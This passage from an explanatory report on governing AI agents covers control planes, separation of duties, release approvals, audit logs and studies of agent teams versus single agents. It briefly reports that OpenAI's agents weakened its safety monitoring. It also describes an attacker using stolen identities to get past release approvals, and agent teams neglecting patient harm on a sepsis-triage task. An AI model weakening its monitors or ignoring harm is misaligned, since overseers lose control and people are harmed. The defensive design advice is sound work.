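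An account with authority over all three duties can defeat the whole arrangement. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental system for running agents that held a credential belonging to the owner of all the company's code repositories. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but the owner could also switch off the restrictions on everyone else. The retailer should keep its equivalent account out of daily use, store its key on a physical device in a safe, and alert someone outside the operations team whenever anyone signs in.

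People who are only allowed to read logs can also gain the power to act if those logs contain credentials. In a separate incident in March, LiteLLM (2026) found that some of its gateway's logs could contain credentials in plain text, visible to certain administrators and to anyone with access to the monitoring data. An auditor at the retailer could have obtained the payment credential that way. Staff can test for this by sending a request that contains a made-up password and searching the logs for it.

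This division should also cover agents, which should hold no rights over the system that supervises them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. An agent at the retailer may draft a new refund rule, but it should have no credential that lets it put the rule into effect, edit the log or turn off an alert.

### Two people for a policy change

If raising the refund cap takes two people, a thief needs two people's credentials and a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice. How much this helps depends on how many people can approve. Suppose each engineer has a 5% chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If two named engineers must approve, the chance that both have theirs stolen is 0.25%. If any two of 20 engineers can approve, the chance that at least two have theirs stolen is about 26%.

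LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. In the week of the attack, it had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often. The attacker had stolen two engineers' identities and used one to start a release and the other to approve it.

Strict approval rules on one repository blocked the attacker's first attempt that day, but the attacker then used the owner's account to turn them off. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's account could also have removed the two-person rule for releases. They believe the attacker used the two engineers' identities to avoid conspicuous log entries.

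For the retailer, the second approver should work in a different department and confirm with a physical key. Any change to the approval rule should need the same approval. Because "Refunds v15" means little to someone in finance, the approver also needs an easy way to judge what a change would do, such as a list of last week's requests that the new rule would have decided differently. Suspending an agent should still take only one person, since waiting for a colleague at night could do more harm than a mistaken suspension.

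### Signed and pinned software

A digital signature shows which system produced a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software is safe. In October, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would presumably have found nothing wrong. The company has since stopped storing a signing key, so there is one fewer key to steal, but a hijacked release system could probably still get valid signatures.

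*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, recommends publishing only through an automated system, so that no developer holds a publishing credential. This stops a thief with a developer's password from uploading software directly. It wouldn't have been enough in October, when the attacker redirected the automated system.

Pinning, which means installing one exact version until someone deliberately chooses another, has a better record. It protected users of LiteLLM's official package in March. In October the packaged versions were malicious too, and customers who had asked for "latest" could receive one. LiteLLM took about two hours and 40 minutes to remove them, partly because it had to wake the people with access.

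If the retailer had pinned its gateway's version and waited three days before adopting any new release, it would have avoided both attacks. The delay works only because other people install new versions immediately and discover the problems. It also holds up urgent security fixes, such as the one for ServiceNow, so these need a faster route in which someone still reviews the changes before they are installed. If a bad version did get through, limiting the gateway's outbound connections to known services would make it harder for malware to send secrets out.

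### Logs in someone else's hands

The outside auditor can use the hashes it holds to detect changes to old records, but not to restore deleted ones. The auditor or another company should therefore also receive a full copy of the records, with customers' details encrypted.

An outside copy protects only the records the gateway has already sent. Someone who controls the gateway can make it write false records or stop writing. A stop is easy to detect because the agents make 2,000 calls a minute, so two minutes without a record should raise an alarm. False records are harder to find, so the retailer still needs its comparison with the payment company's list to catch them.

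### Overseeing the operators

Misuse by staff is hard to detect because each step can be valid. Suppose an engineer's friend has bought a $4,500 sofa. The engineer raises the refund cap to $5,000, an agent refunds the sofa, and the engineer restores the cap ten minutes later. The audit record shows a refund that the policy allowed at the time. Only the policy history looks odd, so the retailer should automatically flag any rule in force for less than a day and every payment made under it.

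An operator might also misuse the control plane without moving any money, for example by reading a former partner's orders, exempting a favoured team from its budget, or changing an agent's instructions so that it approves a relative's complaints.

Administrators take few enough actions for a person to read them all, unlike the agents, which make 2.88 million calls a day. If six administrators each make 20 changes a day, reading all 120 at ten seconds each takes 20 minutes. The reviewer should work in internal audit and report to the board or its audit committee, because an auditor who reports to the head of engineering may hesitate to question the engineering staff. Many banks also require employees in sensitive posts to take two weeks off in a row, since a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface while they are away. The retailer could require the same of its administrators and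 give their duties to someone else during those two weeks.

The auditors need checking too, though they have much less power. They can read customers' data and could ignore what they find, but they can't pay anyone or change a rule. Someone outside the audit team should review the record of their searches.

### When one supplier sells both

Microsoft sells agents, the identities they use, and Agent 365, which supervises them. Because one company supplies all three, it can build checks into its own agents that an outside product couldn't add, and the customer has fewer connections to maintain.

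The customer also depends on the supplier to report its own failures. Microsoft had no plans to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's log. A company that sells agents has less reason than its customers to publicise the agents' mistakes, though this case doesn't show that Microsoft hid the fault to protect sales. A single flaw or stolen administrator account could also affect both the agents and the system meant to monitor them.

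Buying a gateway from a separate company removes the conflict of interest but gives another company access to the keys. LiteLLM, which works with models from many providers, became the route by which some of its customers lost their credentials. A separate company that only checks records is a safer choice, because it needs no power to act. The retailer could buy both the agents and the gateway from one supplier and have its outside auditor receive the list of refunds directly from the payment company. The supplier's contract should require prompt notice of any gap in the logs and allow the retailer to run its own tests. The retailer should also be able to cancel the payment credential without the supplier's help, so that it can stop refunds even if an intruder controls the supplier's console.

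## Deciding how much to centralise

Central control can mean that one orchestrator assigns the agents' work and checks the results, or that one policy engine decides what every agent is allowed to do. A company can centralise either without the other. The retailer's agents, for example, could choose their own tasks under a single set of rules, or one orchestrator could direct agents whose permissions come from ten departments. A study of orchestrators is therefore weak evidence for or against a central policy engine.

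### When a coordinating agent helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. The others had an orchestrator, debate between the agents, or both. A summary of an earlier version, published under the same name (Kim and Liu, 2026), counted 180 combinations of model, design and task set. The current version of the paper has 260 because it adds software repairs and command-line work. Teams normally had three working agents, and every design could use the same total amount of computation, so each agent in a team had less than the single agent.

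The table shows how each design changed the success rate, relative to a single agent:

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

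On the command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered success by 19.2%, and independent agents raised it by 1.7%.

The large gain came from work that divides easily. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. An agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, although a lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used up its budget on messages.

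These results support using an orchestrator for work that splits into independent parts. They don't show that an orchestrator is generally the best way to run a team, since debate did better on three of the five task sets in the table. However a team is organised, adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. That finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks.

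Handling a refund is closer to crafting than to financial analysis because each step depends on the one before. The agent reads the order, checks the payment and then issues the refund. One agent should therefore handle each complaint from start to finish. An orchestrator makes more sense when the purchasing team wants to compare 30 suppliers, because separate agents can assess them in parallel.

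### What "17.2 times" measures

Later papers often quote another result from this study, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents with an orchestrator only 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that teams fail that many times as often as single agents, because single agents failed about half the tasks and 17 times that rate would exceed 100%.

The current version defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level figure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level figures, 17.2 and 4.4, are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. The trace-level measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they never exchange messages.

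*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much splitting a job among agents can amplify failure. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each fails independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the result. The job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is never more than *n* times *p*. If three agents each fail 10% of the time, the job fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.7 times as often as a single agent and within the threefold limit.

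Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level figure didn't significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams, so the retailer shouldn't use it to estimate how many bad refunds an orchestrator would prevent.

### Newer models and fair comparisons

The main experiment used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then tried three newer ones, now outdated themselves, on web research:

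| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

Independent agents had done badly on these tasks, but with both Gemini models they now beat a single agent. The researchers' formula for choosing a design had been right for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it. Its choice for these three models, an orchestrator combined with direct messages between agents, was never the best. A company should therefore compare designs again when it changes models.

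Results from 2026 are mixed on whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent, even when both spend the same amount. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team running Claude Opus 5.5 improved a program's performance 2.13-fold for $300, compared with 1.65-fold for a single agent, but the two were close on another task at $200. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that an orchestrated group beat a single agent on three of four tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found no advantage for a three-role team, even when it had two to three times as much compute.

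One reason for the disagreement may be that a single agent doesn't always use a larger budget. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent running until it had made as many model calls as an orchestrated version. The agent typically ran one action and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out.

Comparisons also mislead when the team has more information than the single agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to prevent this by giving five team designs the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, with no web search. They tested the designs on 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. They let total computing vary between designs and counted it as a cost.

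They scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, known as the Brier score, where lower is better. They then split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, such as when events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. The split matters because very different teams can get the same score. On evenly balanced questions, a team that always says 50% scores 0.25, and so does a team that always says 90% or 10% and is right 70% of the time. The first team's forecasts are useless, but the second's would be valuable after correcting for overconfidence.

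Three of the five predictions Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made about these parts came true, and two designs gave the best accuracy for their cost. But no difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study is more useful to the retailer as a method to copy than as evidence for any particular design.

### Who is responsible for the whole result

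Forming a team changes more than agents' accuracy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions required each program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so each had to favour one goal. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95%, and discharging the rest, would bring the average to $1,445.

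The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and between one and five points lower with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A stronger model, or a good result on one task, therefore does not guarantee that a team will behave like its members.

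These teams already had central coordination. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers tended to stay within their own parts, a pattern the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Three facts about each run explained 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis job: whether anyone tested the complete program on real data, whether anyone noticed harm to patients, and whether anyone tried to fix it.

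The researchers tried several remedies. Averaged over the five models, these were the gains in the share of sepsis cases caught:

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Both the specification and the lead | 31.8 points |
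| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and could change any file. Having programmers review each other's work, or report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably close the gap. The study supports making one agent responsible for the whole result and giving it the power to fix problems. It gives little support for using an orchestrator that only hands out tasks, and it didn't test central permissions.

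The safer programs also cost more to run, so the remedies shifted the trade-off between safety and cost without removing it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on the news job. All the models were Anthropic's.

At the retailer, a refund agent could return $60 for the cracked kettle while a stock agent sends a replacement. Each agent would have done its own task correctly, but the customer would get both a refund and a new kettle. One agent should be responsible for each complaint and able to stop other agents from acting on it.

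### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents can also work for different people who want the same thing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with groups in which each user had their own agent. They tested 77 scenarios in four settings. In three of them, the results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Setting | Agents that could message each other | One coordinator |
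|---|---:|---:|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| Finding urgent clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% |

The figures for the first two settings are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients booked in time whose displaced patients also got a new slot. In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the groups did.

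Larger groups had a problem like the one on the sepsis job. When the number of users sharing a budget grew from four to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

But much of the coordinator's advantage disappeared when the separate agents had better rules. At the clinic, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call. The coordinator apparently worked without these instructions, so they might have helped it too. Agents merging code reached about 97% when they knew the release manager's priorities and the least important change was dropped at the start, and Opus 5 did about as well without a lead agent.

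The clearest case is the group orders, where a small check on the shared system did far more than putting one agent in charge. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5 had ignored a user's request. The agents honoured the request in 45.5% of unchanged reruns, 47.4% of reruns where only a lead agent could place the order, and 73.1% of those where software blocked the order until the agent placing it had read its messages.

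The study therefore supports shared priorities and shared checks more than it supports a single agent serving everyone. It also can't show that one coordinator could serve the users of 500 agents, because the budget groups had at most 16 users and the clinic had at most 52 callers.

Total output can also rise while individual users are harmed. In the budget setting, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than others. Whether one user's agent may cancel another's job is a question of permission, and an orchestrator that maximises total output could easily get it wrong.

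Assigning work doesn't always need a language model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose among jobs using the same shared record. With one model, Sol, groups completed an average of six of the eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers probably helped because identical agents with the same information tend to make the same choice. The retailer can keep agents from choosing the same complaint by using an ordinary queue that gives each complaint to one agent.

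Some teams of agents can work without assignments. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes up to 128 agents that search for information and post what they find in a common store. Because nothing waits for a particular agent, adding one that always failed barely changed the group's score. This approach suits research, where a missed document may turn up later, but not refunds, where every customer needs an answer.

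### One decision, enforced in several places

The second question is who decides permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision point that directs enforcement in the network, the identity service, the machine the agent runs on and the data store.

Companies often let each of these systems apply its own rules. Suppose a retailer's agent reads a list of customers' addresses and then emails a summary to an outside firm. The data store allows the read because the agent needs addresses for its work. The identity service accepts the agent's credential, the machine is in good order, and the network allows connections to the email provider, so the addresses leave the company even though every check passes.

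Under Tallam's design, the agent's plan goes to the decision point first, along with the agent's earlier actions and the chain of people and agents it acts for. The decision point can refuse the email because of the earlier read. If it approves the plan, it tells the other components what to enforce. For example, it tells the identity service to issue a short-lived credential with reduced permissions and the data store to release only certain records. Each component reports back, and the system combines the reports into one audit record. The decision point can also pause, postpone or undo an action, change its inputs, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

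*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) argues for a single decision point because, if every application has its own code for approvals and data protection, the same rule can mean different things in different applications.

Tallam has tested only the core of the design and names a test of the whole system with working agents as the next step. The policy engine narrowed permissions correctly in every trial and made decisions in under ten microseconds, and its log revealed tampering as intended. The results show that central decisions can be fast and consistent, but they don't measure how much harm those decisions prevent.

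The email example shows that some component has to see the whole sequence of actions, but that component may not need to approve actions that can't contribute to a leak, such as a change to a delivery slot. Tallam's design isn't completely central either. Only the centre can permit an action, but any of the four enforcement points can stop one if the instruction conflicts with that point's own limits.

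A single decision can also be divided among several programs. *KedgeFlow* (2026) uses separate components to activate rules, check each request against them, issue permission for an exact action, and track the outcome. This would fit the retailer's separation of duties among its administrators. The paper's evaluation used stand-ins for these steps, so it doesn't show how well the division works in practice.

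### The case for federation

In a federated control plane, several authorities each make decisions for their own area under a common agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the arrangement for separate organisations and says the agreement should cover their obligations, how they configure their agents, how they settle disputes and who is liable. Its examples include banks that share enough data to catch fraud rings without revealing commercial secrets.

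Suppliers have the strongest case for setting their own rules. A supplier is unlikely to let the retailer decide what the supplier's agents may do, or to reveal every rule it applies. Departments have a weaker case because they belong to the retailer, but the furniture department knows more about damaged tables than a central policy team does.

Different countries' laws are another reason. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes common objectives for financial firms, which local rules then translate into the requirements of the EU AI Act, US lending law, and regulators in Britain and Singapore. As its title suggests, purely local checks can miss discrimination that builds up across several decisions. Suppose three agents in turn decide who sees an offer to pay in instalments, who qualifies and who gets final approval. If each passes one group of customers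 at 90% of the rate for another, the first group's overall approval rate is only 73% of the second's. A department that accepts a 10% gap would see nothing wrong at its own step, so somebody has to measure the final result.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) concludes that neither central control nor federation is always better. Central control makes rules, registration and audit simpler, but it concentrates power, adds delay and can stop every agent if it fails. Federation keeps local authority but leads to outdated information, conflicts and slower withdrawal of permissions. The paper proposes a hierarchy in which local authorities make low-risk decisions from stored copies of the rules and refer ambiguous, high-impact or cross-department actions upwards.

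Evidence for federation is also thin. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulates agents from different organisations that are allowed to read but not change each other's data. Adding a policy check raised the share of unauthorised delegations stopped from 16% to 71%. However, the simulation used one monitor with access to every call in every organisation, which real suppliers would probably not allow.

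Another option is one policy service that keeps each department's rules separate. Fatmi describes this for Faramesh, where no decision for one customer of the service may depend on another customer's rules or records. This separation prevents one department's mistake from affecting another, but the retailer's service could not then enforce a refund allowance that all departments share.

### A refund on which two authorities disagree

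Suppose the retailer sells a supplier's coffee machine for $180, and a customer writes that it leaks. The retailer allows refunds of up to $200. The supplier requires customers to return the machine before any refund over $150. The agent asks to refund $180 immediately.

| Arrangement | How it settles the disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One decision point | The retailer has copied the supplier's rule into its own policy as a prohibition | The refund waits for the return |
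| Both must agree | The gateway asks both companies, and the supplier refuses | The refund waits for the return |
| Divided authority | The contract lets the retailer decide on the refund and the supplier decide whether to reimburse it | The customer gets $180 now, and the supplier may refuse to repay it |
| Referral upwards | The gateway notices that the answers differ and asks a named person | The refund waits for that person |

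The single decision point gives a quick answer and one record of the reason. But it applies the wrong limit if the supplier lowers its limit to $100 and nobody at the retailer updates the retailer's copy. Asking the supplier each time avoids outdated copies, but refunds stop whenever either company's policy service is down, which could roughly double the downtime.

Waiting can also be unsafe. If the law in the customer's country required the refund within 14 days and the customer couldn't return the machine in time, a refusal would satisfy the supplier but break the law. The contract therefore has to specify whose rule takes precedence.

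Dividing the authority seems best for this refund. The customer bought from the retailer and shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue. The companies would be left disputing at most $180, which staff can settle later. This wouldn't work for disclosing a customer's address, because a disclosure can't be undone, so both companies should have to agree to that.

### A division for the retailer

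The retailer should make decisions centrally when agents share money, one department's action can harm another, or a mistake can't be undone. Departments can make most other decisions themselves, within central limits.

| Decision | Where | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist, and when to withdraw one | Central | Drills in which departments withdraw agents from every system just as fast |
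| The largest refund and the total allowance | Central | Departments pay refunds from separate accounts |
| Sending customers' data outside the company | Central | Local checks stop as many planted leaks as the central one |
| The format of audit records | Central | Auditors can follow a complaint across departments without a common format |
| Lower refund limits and rules for particular products | Department | Customers exploit differences between departments |
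| Reading stock levels and drafting replies | Department, using a local copy of the rules | Audits trace leaks or bad payments to these steps |
| Who handles a complaint | A queue, with one responsible agent | A team does better for the same spending |
| Reimbursement for a supplier's goods | The supplier, under a contract | Unpaid claims cost more than delayed refunds would |

The retailer can collect some of this evidence quickly. Suppose single agents settle 90% of complaints correctly, and the retailer wants to know whether teams with an orchestrator would reach 93%. It would need about 1,350 complaints for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 16 refunds a minute, the agents would handle all 2,700 complaints in under three hours, but staff would need 45 hours to judge the results at one minute each. Both designs should have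 the same budget, tools and information, and the retailer should count harmful refunds separately from slow or unhelpful replies.

To test permissions, staff could set up sequences in which one department's agent reads invented customer records and another department's agent tries to send them out. They should run the tests first with only the departments' own checks, then with the central check as well. If the central check stops leaks that the departments miss, it is worth the risk of an occasional outage. If it stops no additional leaks over several rounds of varied tests, the retailer could let departments approve routine messages and refer only unusual ones to the centre.
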